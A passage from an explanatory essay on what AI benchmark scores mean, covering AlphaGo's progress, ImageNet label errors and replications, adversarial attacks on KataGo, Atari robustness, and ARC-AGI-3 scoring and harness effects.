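If we allow for Crazy Stone's smaller computer and subtract another dan for the newer version of Zen, AlphaGo's lead shrinks from five dan to about two. At one stone a year, that is two years of progress. But as with chess, about half of the trend came from faster hardware, so two dan is about four years of progress in methods. These figures are very rough. Brundage suggested running Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster comparable to AlphaGo's, which would be a much better test than extrapolating their ratings.

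The size of the team can't be subtracted in the same way. It may explain why DeepMind found better methods sooner, and it makes the result less surprising to someone who knew about the project, but it doesn't make the improvement in methods any smaller.

### Jumps that money can explain

One could reasonably reply to Brundage that a leap in what a program achieves matters regardless of the resources behind it. Grace counts nuclear weapons as a jump of about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit weight of explosive, although the Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars. She lists this huge investment among the possible reasons for the jump but doesn't reduce the figure to account for it. Anyone who had to prepare for nuclear weapons needed to know that they might arrive in 1945, even if they came so early because of greater spending.

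The same reasoning applies to AlphaGo. Earlier Go results came from small teams with modest computers, so they were a poor guide to what a rich company could do. Past results on other tasks may be equally misleading if nobody has spent much on them. Brundage accepts much of this. He sees AlphaGo as evidence that its methods benefit from more hardware and that a large expert effort can solve problems that had seemed very hard. He adds that if DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years later, faster computers might have taken the same methods from amateur to superhuman play in one leap.

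The adjustments are more relevant to forecasting. A company can move from a small computer to a large one only once, and the returns may already be falling when it does. AlphaGo gained only 28 points when its hardware grew from 176 to 280 GPUs. Anyone who treated the whole 2015 jump as the new yearly rate would have expected far too much from hardware. A forecast of the next few years is better if it separately estimates how fast methods are improving and how much more anyone is likely to spend.

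### From scores to usefulness

Scores often jump without a similar jump in usefulness. Grace separated measures of a product's features, such as a ship's size, from measures of what an activity achieves overall. The 16 product features in AI Impacts' collection averaged 4.6 jumps of ten or more years of progress, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 measures. The *Great Eastern* was a huge jump in ship size, but its owners never filled its holds and lost money on it for years.

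The result can also depend on how narrowly the task is defined. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend for sending a 140-character message. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons released much more energy per unit weight than earlier explosives, but they were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion.

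AlphaGo's rating measures how good it is at winning Go games, which is the purpose of a Go program, so the jump was a real gain. However, AlphaGo could not do other tasks. Brundage distinguishes general methods for building narrow systems from methods for building general systems, and he regards AlphaGo as progress on the former. Researchers could only find out whether its methods were useful elsewhere by applying them to other problems. AlexNet's score likewise measured only how well it named objects in photographs, though the faster progress in the following years is good evidence that other researchers could build on its approach.

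Usefulness can also jump while the underlying performance improves steadily. Aeroplanes gained speed and range for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they could not fly far enough. When one first crossed nonstop in 1919, it averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. An image classifier could similarly become much more useful once its error rate is low enough for people to stop checking its answers. Its scores might not jump that year, so one would have to look at how people used it to detect the change.

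## Checking what an image-classification score stands for

A classifier can score higher on ImageNet because it recognises more objects, because its makers have tuned it to particular photographs, or because it has learned the habits of the people who labelled them. Researchers have looked for these effects by testing classifiers on new photographs, correcting the labels and changing how the objects appear. Most of this work concerns ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 photographs with public labels.

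### New photographs from the same source

Researchers try many versions of a classifier on the same photographs and keep the ones that score best. After years of this, a high score may partly reflect tuning that would not help on other photographs. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated ImageNet's original procedure to build ImageNetV2, a new set of test photographs (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

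Recht and colleagues collected photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, viewed the candidates in grids of 48 and selected those that showed a given category. The share of workers who select a photograph is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how clearly it shows the category. For each category, the researchers picked ten photographs with selection frequencies like those of the originals, for a total of 10,000.

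Every classifier did worse on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The table gives top-1 accuracy for four of them.

| Classifier | Original photographs | New photographs | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

PNASNet, the best classifier in the test, fell from 96% to 90% top-5 accuracy, not much above the 2013 competition winner. Drops of this size can't be due to chance, because the margin of error with 10,000 photographs is about one percentage point.

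Recht and colleagues considered two other explanations: either researchers had tuned their classifiers to the old photographs, or the new ones were harder. Tuning should have hurt the later classifiers most, since their makers had the most opportunity to learn what worked on the old photographs. But the ranking hardly changed, and the results lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

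Classifiers that scored a point higher on the original photographs scored slightly more than a point higher on the new ones, so Recht and colleagues thought tuning was an unlikely explanation. They acknowledge that tuning could still have lowered every classifier's score on the new photographs by about the same amount, which their test would not detect.

The slope of 1.11 is weaker evidence than the stable ranking because it depends on the scale used to measure progress. From AlexNet to PNASNet, the error rate fell by 61% on the original photographs but by only 50% on the new ones, so the later classifiers kept their full advantage only when we measure it in percentage points. A harder test could produce that pattern without any tuning to the original photographs.

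The choice of photographs had a surprisingly large effect. Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same pool and checked the labels by hand. When they required each photograph to have a selection frequency of at least 0.7, average accuracy was 3.2 points below the original level instead of 11.8. When they took the ten most frequently selected photographs in each category, it was 2.1 points above. This 14-point range is about as wide as the gap between the worst and best neural networks after AlexNet.

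### Why the new photographs were harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to errors in measuring selection frequency. Recht and colleagues had used about ten workers per photograph. If eight of the ten select a photograph from ImageNet, whose makers had already discarded doubtful ones, its true frequency may well be 80% or higher. If the photograph comes straight from Flickr, where poor matches are common, the measured 80% is more likely to be partly luck. Matching the two sets on measured frequency therefore gives the new set lower true frequencies.

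Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. In one version, the true frequency averages 60% for ImageNet photographs and 50% for Flickr photographs. With n workers per photograph, a share n/(n + 4) of the new set has the same distribution as ImageNet, and the rest has that of unfiltered Flickr photographs. With ten workers, that share is 71% and the true frequency averages about 57% across the new set. Even with 40 workers, the figures reach only 91% and 59%.

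Engstrom and colleagues then measured the real frequencies again, with 40 workers per photograph. The original photographs averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, whereas Recht and colleagues had found the new ones slightly higher. After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop.

So about 70% of the drop probably came from photographs that show their category less clearly. Clarity mattered much more to the classifiers than to trained people, since none of the five labellers Shankar and colleagues tested lost more than a percentage point on ImageNetV2. For a history of progress, the replication is fairly reassuring about gains and rankings, but it also shows that a particular accuracy, such as 83%, is hard to interpret without knowing how the photographs were chosen.

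The replication could not show whether classifiers had learned the original labellers' habits. ImageNetV2 uses the same categories and almost the same labelling procedure as the original ImageNet, so a classifier that had learned those habits would benefit from them on both test sets.

### Wrong, missing and overlapping labels

ImageNet's makers searched the web for photographs of each category and asked workers whether each photograph showed that category. The workers did not choose between categories, and each photograph got one label. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) describes three problems with the labels. Many photographs contain several objects, but the label names only one. Workers who saw a single suggestion sometimes accepted something close, such as "quill" for a feather boa or "passenger car" for a school bus. Some categories are practically duplicates,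 such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", or "laptop" and "notebook".

Beyer and colleagues used six classifiers to suggest further labels. They kept the original label where all six agreed with it, and had five workers review the suggestions for the other 24,889 photographs. They ended up with valid labels for 46,837 photographs and discarded the other 3,163. They call the new labels ReaL, and count a classifier as right if its first guess is any of a photograph's valid labels.

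Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels more directly. They used a classifier's predictions to flag 5,440 suspicious photographs, and five workers checked each one. In 2,916 cases, or 5.8% of the validation set, fewer than three workers accepted the original label. A majority chose the classifier's suggested label in 1,428 of these cases, both labels in 597 and neither in 293. The remaining 598 had no majority.

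The 5.8% is a minimum, because nobody checked the photographs that the method hadn't flagged. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) gives the project's estimate as about 20%, although Northcutt and colleagues' headline figure is "at least 6%". Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as an error, since a label that names the second most prominent object in a photograph is correct but incomplete.

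By 2022, these faults accounted for a large share of the best classifiers' apparent mistakes. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed every remaining mistake that a few leading classifiers made on a set with multiple labels, where the best scored above 97%. They judged nearly half to be acceptable answers. But 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers, so better labels would not have made these classifiers perfect. Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 of the obvious failures into a small test on which they thought classifiers should be nearly perfect.

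### What a rise from 90% to 91% can mean

Suppose a test has 10,000 photographs and 5% of the labels are wrong. A classifier that always named the object correctly would score 95%, because it would disagree with the 500 wrong labels. The table compares an old classifier, which scores 90%, with three possible successors. To keep the example simple, assume that for each of the 500 mislabeled photographs, a classifier either repeats the wrong label or names the object correctly.

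| | Right answers on 9,500 correct labels | Wrong labels repeated, out of 500 | Score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 8,900 | 100 | 90% | 93% |
| Successor A | 9,000 | 100 | 91% | 94% |
| Successor B | 9,100 | 0 | 91% | 96% |
| Successor C | 8,900 | 200 | 91% | 92% |

All three successors gain one point on the test. A's gain is real. B has improved by three points, but its score rises by only one because it no longer gets credit for repeating wrong labels. C has become less accurate and gained its point by repeating another 100 wrong labels. A real improvement can even leave the score unchanged. A classifier that matched 9,000 correct labels and repeated none of the wrong ones would still score 90%, although its true accuracy would be 95%.

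*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that the same procedure produced the labels for the training and validation photographs. If that procedure regularly gave one kind of object the wrong name, a classifier could learn the wrong name in training and get credit for it in the test. If the labeling errors were random, a classifier could hardly ever repeat them, since there are 999 other categories.

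There is good evidence that classifiers do this. Northcutt and colleagues looked at the photographs for which workers had agreed on a replacement label. Larger networks matched the original labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. These photographs were too few to change the ranking on the whole validation set. But Northcutt and colleagues calculate that the small network ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of such photographs rose by 6%.

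Beyer and colleagues found a similar effect in photographs with several valid labels. Most photographs of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A classifier that recognised everything and picked one valid label at random would match ImageNet's label "desktop computer" about 30% of the time. Noisy Student, one of the best classifiers of the time, matched it 71% of the time, so it must have learned which object the label was likely to name. Learning this may be partly useful, since a photograph found by searching for "desktop computer" probably has one as its main subject, but it is a different skill from recognising more objects.

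A one-point gain on the original labels corresponded to a 0.86-point gain on the new ones among the weaker half of the classifiers Beyer and colleagues tested, but only a 0.51-point gain among the stronger half. By contrast, gains had carried over fully to Recht and colleagues' new photographs, which still had labels of the old kind.

### Re-annotating the whole validation set

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thorough correction so far, by a group at the Czech Technical University in Prague. The group trained seven annotators, who worked through all 50,000 photographs. They reviewed related categories together and wrote a definition of each after looking at the photographs, because the official names often didn't fit. For example, most photographs in a category meant for ears of grain show corn.

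The annotators then drew a box around each object and labelled it, with suggestions from two programs. At first they tried to label everything visible, but the result depended on how hard each person looked, so they switched to objects that stand out at first sight. They had to keep revising the rules because of difficult cases, and they were still carrying out a second round of checks when the paper appeared in August 2026.

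Volkov and colleagues reject about 12% of the original labels. In 8.3% of the photographs the label is wrong but another ImageNet category fits, and 3.8% show no object from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the photographs have more than one valid label, compared with 14.9% in Beyer and colleagues' version.

In March, the same group had published results for 625 categories, leaving out most wild animals because identifying them requires expert knowledge. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about language models that accept pictures as well as text, such as GPT-4o. The table shows accuracy before and after the correction in both papers.

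| Classifier | March, original labels | March, new labels | August, original labels | August, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March), GPT-5.4 (August) | 76.4% | 82.4% | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7% | 76.7% | 71.0% | 77.0% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 84.1% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 85.3% | 86.5% | 87.1% | 88.2% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 88.2% | 88.9% | 89.8% | 90.5% |
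| EVA-02 | 90.1% | 90.0% | 91.3% | 91.4% |

The GPT models and Qwen3-VL are language models, and SigLIP 2 learned to match pictures with text. The last three classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels, and they gained the least from the correction, as one would expect if some of their original score came from matching wrong labels.

According to the August figures, 12% of the original labels are wrong, so a classifier that never repeated a wrong label could match at most about 88% of them. EVA-02 matched 90.7% on the full validation set, so it must have repeated at least 1,400 labels that Volkov and colleagues reject.

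The reported scores imply that EVA-02 gave the original label for about 75% of the photographs that show no ImageNet category, and GPT-5.4 for about 40%. Many of these labels are therefore close enough to correct that a system may choose them without having learned ImageNet's labeling patterns. EVA-02's higher figure probably reflects both its familiarity with the labels and its greater overall accuracy.

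### How much of the gap wrong labels explain

Kisel and colleagues conclude that much of the language models' apparent weakness comes from bad labels and unsuitable tests. Correcting the labels reduced EVA-02's lead over GPT-4o from 13.7 points to 7.7 in the March scores. Those scores count every answer as correct on photographs without a valid category. This rule makes little difference, since leaving those photographs out of the corrected scores would put the lead at 8.0 points. In the August scores, which exclude such photographs, EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4 fell from 18.8 points to 13.7.

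Wrong labels therefore account for less than half of the gap in March and about a quarter in August. On the photographs where the original label is the only valid one, EVA-02 still beats GPT-5.4 by 16 points. That comparison slightly favours EVA-02 because it excludes the photographs on which learned habits would cause it to make mistakes. But a gap this large must also have other causes.

Correcting the labels changes which model leads in a few categories. An expert relabeled photographs of weasels, minks, polecats and black-footed ferrets, and found that nearly all the "black-footed ferrets" were domestic ferrets. On 159 of these photographs, EVA-02 led GPT-4o by 74% to 64% with the original labels, but trailed by 81% to 84% with the expert's. GPT-4o's new lead is well within the margin of error for so few photographs, but the fact that it is no longer far behind is more informative.

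The new labels have errors too. Kisel and colleagues had annotators recheck photographs for which they had rejected the original label and GPT-4o disagreed with their replacement. About half the time, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own, without knowing which answer came from which source. Still, Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that model suggestions may influence annotators, which could favour models that make similar suggestions.

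Different corrections can also give very different scores. Volkov and colleagues tested EVA-02 on the photographs that earlier projects had relabelled. On the 20,000 from Shankar and colleagues' project, it scores 96.3% with that project's labels and 91.2% with the new ones. On the 10,000 from *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, it scores 84.7% with that paper's labels and 91.0% with the new ones. With the original labels, it scores about 91% on both samples. The choice of correction changes these scores by five or six points, far more than the one or two that often separate leading classifiers, so anyone reporting a score on corrected labels has to name the correction.

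### How the question changes the score

A conventional classifier has to choose one of the 1,000 categories, but a language model can answer in its own words. Researchers therefore have to decide how to question it and how to interpret the answer. Kisel and colleagues put several versions of the question to GPT-4o, using the same 625 photographs each time:

| Question | Accuracy on the original labels |
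|---|---|
| Four options, with random wrong ones | 99.6% |
| Four options, with wrong ones close in meaning to the label | 95.9% |
| Four options, with wrong ones that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the label | 90.7% |
| All 1,000 categories | 74.7% |

GPT-4o's score on the same photographs can be almost perfect or mediocre, depending on the answer options. Choosing the alternatives to the label at random makes the task easy because the model can eliminate three unrelated answers. It also hides wrong labels. If a photograph of a sidewinder is labeled as another snake and the other three options are pieces of furniture, a good model will pick the other snake and its answer will be marked correct.

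Giving a language model the full list of categories comes closest to what a conventional classifier does, but the model's answers aren't always on the list. LLaVA-OneVision gave answers that weren't on it for 27% of the photographs, and GPT-4o for 5%. LLaVA-OneVision scored 43.4% on the original labels when those answers counted as mistakes, and 52.7% when Kisel and colleagues replaced each one with the category closest in meaning. It scored 62.0% when they asked an open question instead and converted all its answers this way, but InternVL3.5 and GPT-4o did better with the list.

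Kisel and colleagues also found large effects from details that a paper could easily leave out:

- **Number of photographs per request.** LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 42.6% with one photograph at a time to 27.2% with ten. GPT-4o's hardly changed.
- **Order of the photographs.** When all the photographs in a request had the same original label, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 86.0%, because the model tended to give them all the same answer.
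- **Form of the answer.** Qwen3-VL scored 64.2% when it answered with the name of a category and 48.0% when it had to give the category's number.

These effects are larger than the gains from correcting the labels. They also make it unsafe to compare GPT-5.4's lower score in August with GPT-4o's in March. GPT-4o had the full list in the test reported in the table, while GPT-5.4 answered an open question about a different set of photographs. With an open question in March, GPT-4o scored 70.9% on the original labels. Kisel and colleagues also report each language model's result from whichever of the two methods gave it the better score, which somewhat favours these models over the conventional classifiers.

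### Errors in test sets derived from ImageNet

Researchers have built many other test sets with ImageNet's categories, often to find out whether classifiers cope with unfamiliar pictures. Volkov and colleagues estimated how many wrong labels these contain without re-annotating them. They took the photographs on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer, and counted how often that answer contradicted the label. They did the same on ImageNet with the corrected labels, to find out how often the two models are wrong together. The difference gives an estimate of the wrong labels:

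wrong labels = (disagreement on the derived set − disagreement on ImageNet) × photographs on which the models agree

For ImageNetV2, this is (11.15% − 4.74%) × 6,801, or 436 photographs. The results for all six sets are as follows:

| Test set | Pictures | Disagreement on this set | Disagreement on ImageNet, same categories | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 11.2% | 4.7% | 436 |
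| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 14.8% | 2.6% | 433 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 456 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 13.4% | 4.7% | 2,861 |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 9.0% | 5.3% | 436 |
| CounterAnimal | 13,334 | 4.8% | 2.0% | 293 |

Volkov and colleagues treat these numbers as minimums because the numbers exclude every picture on which the two models disagree. This is right only if the models are as reliable on the derived sets as on ImageNet. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers, so the two models may well share more mistakes on it. The estimate for ImageNetV2 is more credible because its photographs resemble those in ImageNet.

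Volkov and colleagues also say that the derived sets "amplify" ImageNet's errors, because the disagreement is 1.7 to 5.8 times as high. But they compare the derived sets' uncorrected labels with ImageNet's corrected ones, and they would need ImageNet's original labels to tell whether the errors had grown. Because the corrected labels accept any of several objects in a photograph, some of the disagreement on the derived sets may come from labels that are incomplete rather than wrong.

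### Distortions, viewpoints and missing context

A classifier that does well on new photographs of the same kind may still fail when conditions change. Recht and colleagues cite experiments in which accuracy fell significantly when researchers rotated ImageNet photographs or added random noise or artificial snow. Training a network to resist one kind of change doesn't necessarily help it resist another. Recht and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand tiny changes designed to mislead it. On their new photographs, it lost about as much accuracy as expected for an ordinary network with the same original score.

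ObjectNet shows everyday objects from unusual viewpoints and in varied surroundings. According to Beyer and colleagues, this makes it a very different test from a new set of ImageNet-like photographs. A low ObjectNet score therefore doesn't prove that a classifier's ImageNet score was inflated, since the classifier may recognise objects well in typical photographs but not in ObjectNet's. An estimated 436 labels are wrong, or 2.3% of the set. If that estimate is roughly right, wrong labels can explain only a small part of a large drop in score.

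Volkov and colleagues marked 410 photographs in the ImageNet validation set that have a single valid label and show a toy, drawing or other imitation of the object. All ten systems they tested did worse on these than on single-label photographs in general. Accuracy fell by 9.8 points for EfficientNetV2, 4.2 for EVA-02 and 2.3 for GPT-5.4. EVA-02 was still more accurate on these photographs than GPT-5.4 (87% against 76%), so a smaller drop doesn't imply better performance. On 284 photographs in which people need to read text to identify the object, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose by 9.5 points and EfficientNetV2's fell by 6.7.

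Volkov and colleagues also cropped the images to each annotated object to see how much the classifiers depended on its surroundings. On the resulting 96,051 crops, EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 58.0%, below that of Gemma 4, a language model from Google, whose accuracy fell from 75.4% to 59.7%. On 38,628 wider crops, each with one annotated object and as much of its surroundings as possible, EVA-02 was ahead again, with 77.8% to Gemma 4's 65.8%.

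Much of EVA-02's lead on whole photographs may therefore come from using the surroundings. This is often useful outside a test too, since a keyboard makes it more likely that the object beside it is a computer mouse. But the tight crops also include many small objects, and EVA-02 trained on whole photographs, so its score on the crops may have fallen partly for these reasons.

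## Checking what a game score stands for

A Go rating or an Atari score can be accurate and still be poor evidence for what people conclude from it. Someone who hears that a program is superhuman may assume that it beats its usual opponents, that nobody could find a way to beat it, that it would cope if the game changed slightly, or that it is clever in general. These claims need different tests:

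| Claim about a program | How to test it |
|---|---|
| It is strong against its usual opponents | Play many ordinary games and calculate a rating |
| It is strong against an opponent looking for weaknesses | Let people or programs study it and try to beat it |
| It can play a changed version of the game | Change the layout or controls without retraining it |
| It has general ability | Give it unfamiliar games and count how much practice it needs |

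### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that is stronger than any human in ordinary play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. These adversaries learned from the results of repeated games against KataGo, which stayed fixed. A Go program normally looks ahead by assuming that its opponent chooses moves the same way it does. The adversaries instead used KataGo's own network to predict its replies, so they could steer the game towards positions that KataGo misjudged.

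The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. In its most effective attack, it lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones around some of the adversary's own, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The adversary otherwise plays badly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that human amateurs easily beat such adversaries.

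The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, so the weakness isn't limited to one copy of KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the paper's authors, learned the method and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training data. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) then trained an earlier adversary further, and it won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. They also found a different attack, in which the adversary gets KataGo to give it two stones. The developer added positions from both attacks in February 2024, but a new adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version. That version searched 65,536 positions a move, 16 times as many as the December version had in its games.

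The lower win rates suggest that retraining made the attack harder, but a superhuman program that loses more than half its games to a poor player still has a serious weakness. Tseng and colleagues also tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network, but newly trained adversaries beat both. No later defence seems to have solved the problem.

### Why the rating and the weakness are both real

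The adversary's 97% score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points. If an amateur then scored 90% against the adversary, a lead of about 380 points, the Elo formula would put the amateur almost 1,000 points above KataGo and predict that the amateur would win more than 99% of their games. In ordinary play, KataGo would win nearly all of them. No three ratings can fit these results, because each player beats one of the others and loses to the other, as in rock, paper, scissors.

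Elo describes each player with a single number. This works well for KataGo against opponents who try to win by playing good Go, as nearly all do. A rare opponent with a special trick hardly affects the rating. If a program scores 95% in 1,000 games against opponents who all have the same rating, its lead over them is about 510 points. Adding ten losses to an adversary with that rating would reduce the lead to about 480. Adding a thousand instead would put the program slightly below its opponents, even though its play hadn't changed.

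The rating is therefore a good guide for choosing a practice partner but a bad one for betting on KataGo against people who have studied it. The adversary's win rate is more relevant to the bet, but it doesn't measure KataGo's worst-case performance, because a better adversary may exist.

There isn't enough evidence to conclude that human champions are more robust than Go programs, because people have never faced an equivalent test. Nobody can freeze a champion's play and practise against it for millions of games. But a champion who lost a large ring of stones would watch for the trick in the next game, whereas KataGo makes the same mistake until its developer retrains it.

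### Atari games with small changes

A small change to a game's layout can expose a weakness in an Atari program, even without a hostile opponent. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky and colleagues trained a standard learning program on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and then changed the layout without retraining it. Moving the paddle slightly closer to the bricks or adding a wall in the middle of the screen was enough to ruin its play. Their own program, which learned how objects affect one another, coped much better, though they gave it a description of the objects instead of only the raw picture.

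The standard program's original score was correct for the original game. The program had probably learned which moves to make when particular patterns appeared in particular places. It would be a mistake to infer from the score that it had learned about paddles and balls in a way a person would recognise.

In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado and colleagues (2018) addressed another weakness of the standard test. The simulated console responds identically every time, so a program can get a high score by memorising a sequence of button presses. They recommended "sticky actions", where the console has a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If a memorised sequence contains 20 changes of action, the chance that all of them happen on time is 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 0.3%. Unlike a program that only replays a sequence,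 one that looks at the screen can correct for a late move.

Machado and colleagues also made the console's alternative game modes and difficulty settings available, so researchers could train a program on one version of a game and test it on another. Sticky actions alone test only whether a program can handle small disturbances. Scores with and without sticky actions are also hard to compare, and a graph that mixes them could show a decline when only the rules had changed.

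Procgen, a set of 16 game-like environments, generates new levels automatically, so researchers can test programs on levels that weren't used in training. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, point out that success on new levels doesn't show that a program can transfer its skill to a different game, where the controls and the objective may change too. They also distinguish reusing a learning method from reusing a trained player. DreamerV3, for example, learns more than 150 tasks with the same training settings but trains a separate player for each, so its results are good evidence that the method is general but no evidence that any one player is.

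### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge or giving it more practice. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. By this standard, the Atari program Agent57 learns inefficiently despite being very skilful, since it needed decades of simulated play.

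Chollet's distinction suggests a better test for the Breakout program. After moving the paddle, researchers could let the program practise and count the games it needs to recover, instead of only recording that it fails. If it recovered in ten games, much of what it had learned would be reusable, but if it needed as long as it took to learn the game originally, it would have learned little beyond the one layout.

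The main objection is that general ability has no agreed scale either. One program might learn any puzzle game within 100 moves but never learn an action game, while another learns both kinds in 10,000 moves. Which is more general depends on which games count and how much weight learning speed gets. Chollet's practical answer is to compare systems with people on tasks that require only basic knowledge nearly everyone has, such as what an object is. That gives a usable scale, but it measures efficiency at tasks chosen to suit people.

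Practice is even harder to measure for language models, because they learn from an enormous amount of text before they see a new game. They are extremely inefficient learners if we count all that text as practice, but they may be more efficient than people if we count only their moves in the new game.

### How the ARC-AGI-3 score works

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded. Its scoring counts only the moves. The games have no instructions, so players must discover the controls, rules and goal by acting. Later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official tests of AI models, and 55 private ones for a competition.

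ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public before the release. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. *Schema* gives the following score for a game with L levels:

score = the smaller of A/T and B/T

T = 1 + 2 + … + L

A = the sum of the level numbers the player completed

B = the sum, over the same levels, of level number × min(1.15, (h/a)²)

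Here h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the player used. Later levels count for more, and the square makes wasted actions expensive. In a six-level game, T is 21, which gives these scores:

| Result in a six-level game | Score |
|---|---|
| Completes only level 1, with as many actions as the baseline | 4.8% |
| Completes levels 1–3, with as many actions as the baseline | 28.6% |
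| Completes all levels, with twice as many actions | 25.0% |
| Completes all levels, with 25% more actions | 64.0% |
| Completes all levels, with half as many actions | 100.0% |

A player who finishes a game slowly can score less than one who gets halfway through at human pace. The final score is the average over all games.

The best model at the release in March 2026 was Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It scored 0.50% after a rescoring in April, the figure Buntz (2026) uses in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. If every game had six levels, a model could get 0.50% by completing the first level at the human pace in one game out of ten and no other levels. The score therefore doesn't mean that the model has one two-hundredth of human ability.

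A typical person scores below 100%. People can solve every game, but not everyone solves all of them, and many use more actions than the baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. OpenAI has an interest in the comparison, but the scoring formula makes a figure well below 100% plausible.

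Part of the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 for models may come from its grid of coloured squares. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five of the public games, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of them. The text versions aren't exact equivalents, since some of the original puzzles are spatial, and clearing a level is easier than clearing it efficiently. Still, a model that scores very low on ARC-AGI-3 may be able to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game.

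### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with one harness and 99.9% with another. The harness is the software that sends the model the state of the game, receives an action, sends back the new state, and determines what the model can remember between moves.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both. The Standard harness is a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models. The model keeps only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's maker designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that they still fit. ARC Prize ran both at six settings for how much the model reasons:

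| Reasoning setting | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting. Without it, more reasoning usually helped, but Astra scored lower at the low setting than with no reasoning. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so differences of a point or two in the adapter column may be chance, but the gap between the harnesses is far too large for that. Since the model and the games are the same, the gap comes from what the harness lets the model carry over.

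The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models under the same conditions. The 99.9% score shows how well Astra plays with features that OpenAI's customers can use. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapter is hard to dismiss as an unfair advantage over people.

In an earlier dispute about OpenAI's settings, Chollet accepted general features that any customer can use but rejected harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, had already excluded domain-specific harnesses from the official leaderboard, though it predicted that the most general ideas from them would end up in the companies' own products.

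### Efficiency at a price

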